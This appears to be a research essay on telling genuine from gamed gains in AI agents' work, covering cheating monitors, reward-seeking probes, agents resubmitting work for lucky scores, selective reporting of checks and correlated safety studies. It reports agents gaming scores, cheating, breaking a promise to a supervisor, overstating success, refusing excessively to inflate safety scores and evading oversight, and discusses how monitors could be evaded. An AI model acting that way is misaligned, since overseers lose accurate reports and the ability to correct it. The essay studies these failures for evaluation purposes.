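The monitor's sensitivity seems unlikely to be as low as 5%, because the agents often discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning. For this reason, Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but it warns that future models may be less open. The researchers could measure the sensitivity directly by inserting known cheating into some of the logs, as HackBench does.

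The 2.4% also seems to leave out methods that raise the safety score by making a model refuse too much, though the full rate of gaming would include them. The monitor's instructions covered tricks that raise a score without a genuine safety improvement, but excessive refusal was not among the three kinds of cheating the researchers confirmed. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers rejected 69 of 340 submissions (20%) at least partly because the model refused too much. With a 72-billion-parameter model, they rejected 84 of 227 (37%) on the same grounds.

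### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Most checks look for signs that are less common in gamed results than in genuine ones. A better probe creates a situation in which gaming and genuine improvement would lead to different behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) designed one for models that may be pursuing the approval of their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs.

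An honest model and a model that optimizes for a high score will both tell the truth if the grader rewards honesty. Truthful answers then have a likelihood ratio of 1, however many the evaluator collects. The two models should behave differently only if the grader appears to reward something else.

Telling a model in a prompt what its grader prefers doesn't work reliably, because the model may recognise a test. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe the grader's preferences as fact. The method has three steps:

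1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers one behaviour and the developer prefers the opposite.
2. Train a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the first behaviour.

If the first copy shows the behavior more often, the model is following the grader's preference. The documents need to include an opposing preference because, in early trials, they described only one party's preference and models assumed that others agreed. One model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

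The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capabilities training, without safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

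Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model resembles the late version or the early one, and runs each copy once. The chance that the first copy breaks its promise and the second keeps it is 0.87 × 0.91 = 0.79 for the late version and 0.40 × 0.76 = 0.30 for the early one. This outcome therefore favours the late version by a modest likelihood ratio of 2.6. The evaluator can easily repeat the test hundreds of times, but repetition won't correct a flaw in the documents, such as more persuasive writing about one party, because every run would share it.

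Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known aims. They trained three models, each to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and the method correctly identified each model's aim on a set of short programming tasks. They also tested a model that other researchers had trained to game its tasks. Its gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

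The probe measures a model's disposition, so it bears on the prior odds but doesn't settle whether a particular result is genuine. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), points out that a model can game tests out of habit without thinking about a grader, and one that seeks approval may behave well as long as that earns approval.

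In the ten-failures study, the probe would be most useful on the trained models. If a model became more honest only because it learned that graders reward honesty, it should become less honest when it believes the grader wants something else. The small models in the main study may have little concept of a grader, so the probe would probably reveal more about a larger one. Chen and colleagues also had agents train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents in that experiment optimised the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

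### Choosing a comparison group

Published rates of gaming vary widely. Rogero cites a finding by the research group Transluce that nearly 2% of real coding sessions contained severe cases of an AI overstating its success or evading oversight. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that rates on hacking tasks ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 among models tested by the British government's AI safety institute (AISI). AISI uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. The rate on BaitBench's planted shortcuts was 57%. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early set of coding tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in about 80% of its attempts.

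The combined likelihood ratio from four passed checks is 81 if the checks are independent, but might be only 10 if they share a flaw.

| Base rate of gaming | Probability of genuine gain, ratio 81 | Probability of genuine gain, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 99.97% | 99.8% |
| 57% | 98.4% | 88% |
| 80% | 95.3% | 71% |

With a likelihood ratio of 81, the gain is very likely genuine at all three base rates of gaming, but the chance of gaming still ranges from about 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 21. With a ratio of 10, the choice of comparison group could change the decision. At a base rate of 2.4%, the checks hardly matter, because the result already has a 97.6% chance of being genuine before them.

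Choosing a rate for the same model isn't enough. Opus 4.8 had a rate of 2.4% in the ten-failures study. Rogero also cites a review by the software company Cursor of the same model's work on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems. In 63% of its successful solutions, the model had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out. The first figure covers all attempts, while the second covers only successes. The opportunities also differed, because the answers to the programming problems were available, while the ten-failures study kept its test questions out of the agents' reach.

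The ease of gaming is therefore probably the most important feature to match, followed by the model and the definition of gaming. Instructions are a less reliable guide. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, asking a model not to reward hack lowered the rate only from 80% to 70%, and the rate was 95% when the model was asked to use methods the designer intended.

The comparison group should also have reached the same stage of selection. For a winning method in the ten-failures study, the group could be the top three methods for each failure, 30 in total, instead of all 1,601. One of the 30 (3.3%) involved confirmed cheating, but with so few methods the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 17%. Allowing for cheating that the monitor missed and for gains that come from refusing too much, a base rate of gaming of around 10% seems more defensible than 2.4%. A likelihood ratio of 10 in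 favor of genuine improvement still gives a 99% probability that the gain is genuine, and a ratio of 2 gives 95%.

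## Agents that resubmit work until it scores well

In the two previous studies, some agents repeated a training run or changed its random seed and kept the luckiest result. In 2026 the research organisation Arcadia Impact described three cases in which its agents could similarly resubmit finished work until it scored well. In each run, four to six Claude agents received a task and a description of how their work would be scored. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. A program scored each submission on hidden data and posted the result on a leaderboard, where the agents could also read each other's work.

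### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

One task was to teach a language model invented bundles of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a bundle's missing members. Scores rose steadily, but one agent decided that the differences between its best submissions were mostly noise, and made at least ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping for a lucky score. When the researchers asked about this, it said that only its highest score counted, and that without the competition it would have stopped much earlier. Another agent abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's, and a third ignored the public test and optimised directly against the hidden score.

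A second group of agents had to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and make it survive further training. Their scores reached the maximum almost immediately. The agents then designed their own harder tests and eventually found a method that worked. The researchers considered this by far their most successful run, and a repeat with one fewer agent went much the same way. The researchers suggest that the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise the score. That is plausible, but the three tasks also differed in other ways, including how clearly anyone could measure success. A fairer test would use one task and vary only whether the agents can raise the score.

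The third task was to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions. Language models scored the drafts erratically, and one agent noted that the same text had received both 5.75 and 3.0. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, and all the agents had settled on resubmitting the same work until it got a better score. The researchers told them to try something new, changed the scoring weights, and supplied a draft of their own, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. When the researchers repeated the task with a different Claude model and didn't intervene, it ended similarly. They acknowledge that they may have encouraged this by choosing the post's conclusion in advance.

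### What the researchers missed

The researcher who ran the concept task knew it well, yet reported that every agent had stayed focused on valuable work. With the repeat of the blog task, the researcher made the opposite mistake and wrote off the whole run, although one agent had spent part of it collecting real data from an online forum. (That agent then lost first place and went straight back to chasing the score.)

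The team discovered these episodes through check-ins. Partway through a run, they copy an agent's conversation and ask the copy what its goal is and whether it would behave differently without the competition. Another model rates the agent's goal and behaviour from 0 (pursuing only the score) to 100 (pursuing what the researchers want).

As on BaitBench, an admission of gaming is useful evidence, but a reassuring answer is weak evidence. The question about competition also hints at what the researchers suspect, which could change the answer. The researchers found misbehaviour by looking where ratings dropped, so they would tend to miss an agent that gamed the score and gave good answers. The submissions are a better record of that kind of gaming, because a program can find near-duplicates in them without asking an agent anything.

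### How far the best score lies above the truth

Suppose that 150 submissions are equally good and that each score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. The average score will be about right, but the highest will be too high:

expected highest score = true value + *c* × standard error

The multiplier *c* rises with the number of submissions, from 1.0 for 4 submissions to 1.8 for 16, 2.6 for 150 and 3.2 for 1,000. If every submission would get 60% of questions right in the long run, and the test has 400 questions, the standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 2.4 percentage points. The best of 150 submissions will then score about 66% on average, because luck alone adds 2.6 × 2.4, or about 6 points.

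The assumption of independent noise matters. A fixed test gives identical programs the same score, so an agent has to change something to get another chance, but an AI judge can score the same text differently every time. The debate scores in the blog task ranged from 3.0 to 7.33, and noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.8 would produce a range that wide among 150 equally good drafts.

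Submissions usually differ in quality as well as luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, show how to divide the winner's lead over the average submission into a real part and a lucky part. If *s* is the standard deviation of true quality and *e* is the standard error of a score, then:

real share of the lead = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

In the example, *e*² is 6. If true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the real share of the winner's lead is 1/7. The winner will lead the average submission by about 7 points, of which 1 is real.

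Hu and Tang tested this on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. When the models used 16 questions to choose between rewrites, their final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts. When GEPA used 16 questions to choose between prompts for sorting bank customers' queries, the gain was 18.8 points by its own scoring, but the real gain was 1.2.

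Such a process can make a model worse while recording only improvements. Suppose each new version is 1 point worse than the current one, and an agent compares four new versions per round with independent errors of 2 points each. At least one will look better than the current version in 77% of rounds. After 20 rounds the agent will have recorded about 15 improvements, and the model will be about 15 points worse. This calculation assumes new questions every round. The loss may be smaller if the agent reuses questions, because a version chosen for its luck on those questions is harder to beat on them. In one of Hu and Tang's experiments that reused 16 questions, the models' own scores rose by 12.5 points while their true accuracy stayed about the same.

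An agent that mistakes lucky scores for real improvements will also waste effort building on them. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, examined logs of agents trying to train a small language model faster. Only 16% of the experiments that the agents considered improvements had really beaten the best result so far, and 60% of follow-up experiments built on a false win. On chip design, 29% of claimed improvements were real, compared with 31% of experiments on which the agents gave no verdict, so an agent's claim of success there was essentially no evidence of real improvement.

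The same mistake is common outside AI. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found that 53 of 55 management papers estimated a policy's benefits with a method that can show gains of around 60% when the true effect is zero.

### Scoring the winner again

The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of data and score it on another. The luck that helped it win does not carry over, so its new score is right on average. In the example where quality varies, the winner would score about 67% on the first test and 61% on new questions.

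The new score still has a margin of error. Hu and Tang compared the starting and final instructions on 64 questions that had not been used in the selection. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the remaining error is about as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

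The evaluator also has to choose the winner before the new test. If they retest ten finalists of equal quality and report the highest new score, that score will again be too high, by about 1.5 standard errors. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a stricter procedure for comparing prompts. They freeze a shortlist when the search ends and set aside separate questions for evaluation. They then split those questions repeatedly, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. In their experiments, the best candidate's reported score was 1 to 3 points higher on average than the score from their procedure, though part of the gap arises because their procedure scores a weighted mixture of candidates instead of a single winner.

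As with the transfer tests in the weak-to-strong study, a new test does not correct for a flaw that both tests share.

### Four passes out of ten checks

An agent can also select which checks to report. In the running example, genuine results pass each check 90% of the time and gamed ones 30% of the time, so four passed checks have a combined likelihood ratio of 81. Suppose the agent tried ten checks and showed the evaluator four passes. If it would have done so whenever it had four passes to show, the evaluator has learned only that at least four of the ten checks passed. The probability of that is 0.35 for gamed results and nearly 1 for genuine ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.9.

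| Checks tried | Chance of at least four passes, gamed | Chance, genuine | Likelihood ratio | Probability of genuine gain, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 66% | 81 | 98.8% |
| 6 | 7% | 98% | 14 | 93% |
| 10 | 35% | 100% | 2.9 | 74% |
| 20 | 89% | 100% | 1.1 | 53% |

If the evaluator doesn't know how many checks the agent tried, they should average the probabilities over the possible numbers. Suppose 4 and 20 checks are equally likely, whether or not the gain is genuine. The chance of seeing four passes is then 83% for a genuine result and 45% for a gamed one, a ratio of 1.8. So even a moderate suspicion that the agent selected which checks to report removes most of the passes' value as evidence.

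The ratio also depends on the agent's rule for choosing what to show. Yudkowsky's essay on filtered evidence, on Read the Sequences, describes a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they had decided beforehand to report those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If they report every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

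The same is true of the ten checks. If the agent shows every pass it has, four passes mean six failures. Each failure has a ratio of 1/7, so the combined ratio is 81/7⁶, or about 1 to 1,450 against genuine gain. So the same four passes can be strong or weak evidence for genuine gain, or overwhelming evidence against it. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a clever arguer who lists favourable signs one by one. The listener's confidence should rise with each sign and then drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener then learns that there are no more.

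Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore any unwelcome argument. An evaluator who already knows the results of all ten checks loses no information when an agent mentions only four of them. A likelihood ratio of 2.9 is still evidence, about as strong as a single check that nobody selected.

### When selection helps the evaluator

The best of several results can be more informative than one chosen at random. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees one random measurement with one who sees the highest of several. Both know how the measurement was chosen. The highest measurement is more informative with normal noise, but less informative with exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail. With normal noise, the advantage grows with the number of measurements.

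The reason is that selection changes the spread of the results as well as raising them. An evaluator who knows the number of attempts can subtract the expected increase, so only the spread causes errors. The standard deviation of the highest of ten results is 0.59 times that of a single result with normal noise, and 1.24 times with exponential noise.

An evaluator who knew that an agent had made ten equally good attempts could subtract 1.5 standard errors from the best score and get a better estimate than from one random attempt. Averaging all ten scores would be better still, because the average has a standard error only 0.32 times that of a single score. Subtracting 1.5 standard errors corrects only for random noise. If one of the ten attempts exploited a flaw in the test, the agent would probably report that one, and the subtraction would not correct for the exploit.

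People may not make the correction anyway. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment based on the same model. Participants playing the researcher selected results much as the theory predicts, but those playing the evaluator departed from it significantly.

Di Tillio and colleagues also consider a sender who can disclose as many results as they like. A sender with good results will show all of them, so an evaluator should suspect one who shows only some, and in theory everyone discloses everything. A genuine improvement would usually pass nine of the ten checks, and showing all ten results would give a likelihood ratio of about 2,800 in its favour, compared with 2.9 for showing only four passes. An honest agent therefore has good reason to report every check, including the one it failed. But when results take a lot of effort to read and attempts take little effort to make,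 the evaluator may do better to ask for a fixed number of results and allow for the sender having selected them. This matters for research agents that make a couple of hundred submissions per run.

### Gaming among the top results

Evaluators mostly see the highest-scoring results, which are more likely to involve gaming than the rest. Suppose that 5% of an agent's results are gamed, and that 20% of gamed results but only 1% of honest ones reach the top of the leaderboard. Out of 1,000 results, 10 of the 50 gamed ones and 9 or 10 of the 950 honest ones would reach the top. About half of the top results would therefore be gamed, compared with 5% overall.

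The share of gaming rises as the cutoff gets stricter. If scores are normally distributed and gaming adds 1.5 standard deviations, which roughly matches the figures above, the result is:

| Honest results above the cutoff | Gamed results above the cutoff | Share of results above the cutoff that are gamed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 24% |
| 1% | 20% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 5.6% | 75% |

An evaluator who ignores this will be overconfident. Starting from the overall rate of 5%, four selected passes with a ratio of 2.9 would give a 98% probability that a top result is genuine, when the correct figure is 73%. If the prior odds come from top results, the evaluator shouldn't count the high score again as a sign of gaming.

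Top results may also get more scrutiny, which works in the other direction. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computing tasks for agents, runs automatic checks for misconfigured submissions but also relies on outsiders to find cheating afterwards. Its *Leaderboard Integrity Update* lists several cases, including an agent whose developers had stored encrypted solutions inside its program. Until someone examines a top result in this way, its high rank is a reason to suspect gaming more.

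### Checks that agents learn to pass

A check's likelihood ratio depends on how often gamed results pass it, and they pass more often when agents can keep trying. If a check is noisy, like the AI judge in the blog task, each attempt is a new chance, so an agent can resubmit the same work until it passes.

| Attempts allowed | Gamed results that pass at least once | Genuine results that pass at least once | Likelihood ratio for a pass |
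|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 51% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 97% | 100% | 1.03 |

If an agent gets five attempts at each of the four checks, the combined likelihood ratio falls from 81 to about 2. This happens even if the agent doesn't understand the checks.

An agent that learns from its failures can do more damage, because it can look for methods that pass reliably. Training has the same effect. If developers reward a model for passing a check, or discard versions that fail it, the check won't be able to detect most of the gaming that survives. This can happen even if the developers never told the model that the check exists.

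A check that works well now may become less reliable once agents are trained to avoid it. Shi and colleagues built a program that uses a language model to search agents' logs for signs of gaming. It flagged 10 of 11 runs that a benchmark's own auditors had found to involve cheating, and 12 or 13 of the other 79. A clean log therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 9 in favour of an honest run, although with only 11 cheating runs the ratio could be as low as 2. None of the agents had information about the program. If agents trained to avoid its flags could escape them in 60% of gamed runs, the ratio for a clean log would fall to 1.4. Shi and colleagues name this kind of evasion as the next thing to test.

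An evaluator can slow the decline by reserving some checks whose results agents never see. They should also measure how often gaming passes the checks, using agents that have had as much opportunity to optimise as the agent being evaluated. A rate measured on agents that had one attempt will be too low for agents that had a hundred.

Telling an agent that the visible score isn't the real goal may not stop it from gaming that score. One developer asked Claude Fable to write a program that redraws pictures as polygons, and told it that only a final test on unseen pictures would count. The agent's last 13 submissions still differed only in their random seeds. The developer had required 20 submissions, so the agent may have been filling a quota.

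### What a full record can restore

If the evaluator chooses four checks before the agent starts, allows one attempt at each and sees every outcome, selection no longer reduces the likelihood ratio, and four passes again give a ratio of 81. If the agent chooses the checks, a complete log lets the evaluator count the failures too. The system that runs the agent should write this log, since the agent could leave attempts out. When agents share a leaderboard, the evaluator should count every agent's attempts, because the winning score is the best of them all.

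Changing the scoring rule can also remove the reason to resubmit. Arcadia Impact's agents resubmitted because their highest score counted. If the final ranking depended on one new evaluation of each agent's chosen submission, an earlier lucky score would not help. Averaging all the scores for identical work would have a similar effect, though an agent could get around this by making trivial changes.

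These measures correct the evaluator's estimate but don't necessarily produce better work. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a change, including one that required it to win on two separate halves of the data. None led to better final results than accepting whatever scored higher, partly because stricter rules also reject real improvements. A research team might therefore let its agents search freely, as long as it doesn't use the scores from that search to estimate the improvement.

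Once agents have learned to pass a check without genuinely improving, a complete log of their attempts can't make a pass strong evidence again. If gamed results now pass 83% of the time on the first attempt, the likelihood ratio is at most 1.2, even if the evaluator chose the check in advance, so the evaluator needs a different check.

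## Safety assessments built from many agreeing studies

An evaluator can see from a complete log every check that an agent ran, but not whether all the checks depend on the same mistake. This matters when assessing whether a new AI model is safe, because the assessment has to rely on many indirect studies, some of which AI agents now carry out. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that such studies could together make a dangerous model look safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

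Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents researches the safety of the next. The results are combined into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Developers can't safely test this by releasing the model and seeing whether it causes a disaster, so they rely on proxies such as honesty tests. Some studies may draw the wrong conclusion from their proxy. But the assessment can also fail when every study is correct within its stated uncertainty, if whoever combines them misjudges how those uncertainties are related.

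### Ten papers that share an assumption

In the main example, agents write ten papers, each with evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten might rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, so suppose an evaluator thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or scheming before reading the papers. If the theory is right, each paper supports safety 90% of the time for a safe model and 30% of the time for a scheming one. If the theory is wrong, each paper supports safety 90% of the time either way. An evaluator who is certain of the theory multiplies ten ratios of 3 and puts the chance of scheming at about 1 in 59,000. If there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong, the combined ratio is 20, and the chance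 of scheming is 1 in 21.

Trusting AI-written papers less doesn't fix this. An evaluator who halved each paper's weight in decibans would still get a combined ratio of 243, 12 times too high.

Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of correlated uncertainty:

- Agents: they may share weights, architecture and training data, and agents trained with the same reward model inherit its biases.
- Human reviewers: they may share biases that lead them to overlook the same errors.
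- The research process: studies may share assumptions, methods and concepts.

Some of these links are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique. Others may appear suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at the same time.

### One flaw that passes four checks

In the running example, 90% of genuine results and 30% of gamed ones pass each check. Suppose that these rates stay the same, but 25% of gamed results exploit one flaw that gets them through every check. The other gamed results must then pass each check 1/15 of the time, because 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/15 = 0.30.

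P(all four pass | gamed) = 0.25 + 0.75 × (1/15)⁴ ≈ 0.25

P(all four pass | genuine) = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656

The combined likelihood ratio is 0.656/0.25, or about 2.6, instead of 81. From even odds, the probability of genuine gain is 72% instead of 98.8%. As with the related benchmarks in the ten-failures study, adding checks that are open to the same flaw can't raise the ratio above 1/0.25, or 4.

| Share of gamed results with the flaw | Correlation between two checks among gamed results | Ratio for four passes | Ceiling for any number of checks | Probability of genuine gain, from even odds |
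|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 81 | None | 98.8% |
| 1% | 0.02 | 38 | 100 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.12 | 12 | 20 | 92% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 6.4 | 10 | 87% |
| 25% | 0.78 | 2.6 | 4 | 72% |

A flaw in 1% of gamed results cuts the likelihood ratio by more than half. Few evaluators would worry about a correlation of 0.02, and they would need about 7,000 results known to be gamed to distinguish it from zero.

### Groups that fail together

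Bowkis and colleagues also point out that groups of papers can be dependent even when no two papers are correlated. Suppose that 84% of gamed results are aimed at one of the four checks, chosen at random, and pass only that one. Another 9% pass all four, and 7% pass none. Each check then has a pass rate of 30%, and any two checks both pass 9% of the time, as they would if they were independent (30% of 30%). But all four also pass 9% of the time, rather than the 0.8% that independence would give, so the true likelihood ratio is 7.3. An evaluator who tested every pair of checks for correlation would find none and report a ratio of 81.

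This happens to some extent with real AI models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. With so few joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen explains the excess with the same formula as in the running example, but with problems that every model fails in place of gamed results that pass every check.

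Even an ordinary correlation makes unanimous mistakes much more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong on one question in 20 million. If the underlying correlation is 0.2, they are all wrong on one in 2,000, and if it is 0.5, on one in 66. The simulation uses the kind of statistical model that underestimated joint failures in Chen's data, so unanimous mistakes could be even more common in practice.

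### The most that correlated sources can be worth

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) asked how many independent sources would give as much information as a set of correlated ones. The simplest version of their answer, restated in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* by Broomell and Budescu, assumes that *J* sources each give a numerical estimate, that their errors are normally distributed with the same variance, *σ*², and that any two errors have the same correlation, *ρ*.

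1. The average of the *J* estimates has an error variance of *σ*²[1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*]/*J*.
2. The average of *n* independent estimates has an error variance of *σ*²/*n*.
3. The two are equal when *n* = *J*/[1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*].

As *J* grows, *n* approaches 1/*ρ*, because averaging removes the errors particular to each source but not the error they share. With a correlation of 0.3, ten sources are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 3.3, and no number of sources is equivalent to more than 3.33.

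A similar limit applies when experts give probabilities. According to *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), a large group of experts who all have the same correlation *ρ* with each other carries at most 1/*ρ* times the weight of one expert. If each expert alone would contribute 4.8 decibans and the correlation is 0.5, the group can contribute at most about 9.5 decibans, a likelihood ratio of 9.

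The assumption of normal errors matters. In the row of the table above where 1% of gamed results have the flaw, the correlation is 0.024, so under the formula a large number of checks would count as 42 independent ones. Their combined ratio would be about 10²⁰, while the true ceiling is 100. The formula suits many small errors that partly overlap, but it can badly understate the danger from one rare flaw that defeats every check.

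The general formula, which allows sources to differ in accuracy, has another weakness. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) show in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that it gives bizarre results when the sources' errors are almost perfectly correlated. Suppose one source's typical error is twice the other's and their errors have a correlation of 0.99. The formula treats the pair as equivalent to 13 independent sources as accurate as the better one, because it uses the worse source to subtract the shared error. That figure is reliable only if the correlation is known extremely precisely.

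### When unanimity lowers confidence

In the running example with a 25% flaw, additional passes eventually count against the result:

| Checks, all passed | Ratio if independent | Ratio with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 81 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.4 |
| 14 | 4.8 million | 0.9 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 0.5 |

Passing all 14 checks is slight evidence of gaming, because results with the flaw always pass them all, while genuine results usually fail at least one.

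Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, work through several cases of this kind, including one about police line-ups. Using rates from earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume that 1% of line-ups are biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that each witness in those has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If three witnesses all pick the suspect, the chance of guilt rises from 50% to 94%. If ten do, it is only 59%, and no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%.

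Gunn and colleagues also discuss the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all its judges voted to convict. The Talmud's stated reason was that a sentence had to wait until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. The rule also makes statistical sense, because in their model, with 23 judges and a 1% chance of biased proceedings, the probability of guilt after a unanimous vote is only about 59%.

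Unanimity lowers confidence only if a hidden flaw produces agreement more reliably than the truth does. In the line-up example, the figures are 90% for the flaw and 52% for the truth. If the flaw lets gamed results pass the checks only as often as genuine ones do, as in the earlier example of several benchmarks, the likelihood ratio levels off but doesn't fall.

An imperfect record can therefore be better evidence than a perfect one. Suppose results with the flaw pass each check 99% of the time instead of always. Passing all ten checks then gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, while passing nine gives 17. An evaluator shouldn't make this a rule that agents know about, because an agent could then fail one check on purpose.

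### Whether varied evidence always confirms more

The obvious response to a shared flaw is to use more varied evidence. This follows what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis: other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than similar evidence does. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found exceptions in which results from one instrument confirm a hypothesis more strongly than results from several independent ones.

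In a simple version of their model, an instrument has a 10% chance of being reliable, in which case it always reports the truth. Otherwise it gives a positive report at random 20% of the time, whatever the truth is. Two positive reports from separate instruments have a likelihood ratio of (0.28/0.18)², or 2.4, in favour of the hypothesis. Two positive reports from the same instrument have a ratio of 0.136/0.036, or 3.8. The repeated report is more convincing because an unreliable instrument would seldom give two positives in a row, so the second one suggests that the instrument works.

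In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) objects that unreliable sources are often systematically biased instead of random. Suppose each unreliable instrument is stuck on one answer, which is positive for 20% of them. A second positive from the same instrument then adds nothing, and the likelihood ratio for the pair is 1.6. Positives from two separate instruments still give 2.4, so they are stronger evidence.

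Claveau also considered partial independence and found that more independence doesn't always give stronger confirmation. Landes (2020) replied in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent. In later work with Olivier Grenier, Claveau found more exceptions and called the thesis at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

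Claveau's first point seems more relevant to research agents. Repeating a test can expose a judge that answers at random, but an agent that optimises against a judge will look for a bias it can exploit every time. Repetition doesn't expose such a bias, so using varied tests is usually better.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

It is harder to establish whether AI-written studies are strongly correlated. The best evidence comes from questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures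 were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models when it compared each only with other developers' models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors weaken a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the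 correlation to 0.46.

Across four datasets, the standard methods for improving how votes are combined closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting could not show which one, because the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

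Copies of one model make even more similar errors. In one of Chen's experiments, repeated answers from a single model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. By the same formula, any number of copies would count as at most 1.25 independent sources. Anthropic's teams of Claude agents are also copies of one model, but their findings should be less alike than repeated quiz answers because the agents have different starting directions and run real experiments.

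Agreement between models is still useful evidence. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a whole panel agreed on a wrong answer for only six of 198 science questions. The researchers counted four of the six as real shared errors, each caused by a convention or rule of thumb that the models had in common, such as reporting the energy of a reaction per mole.

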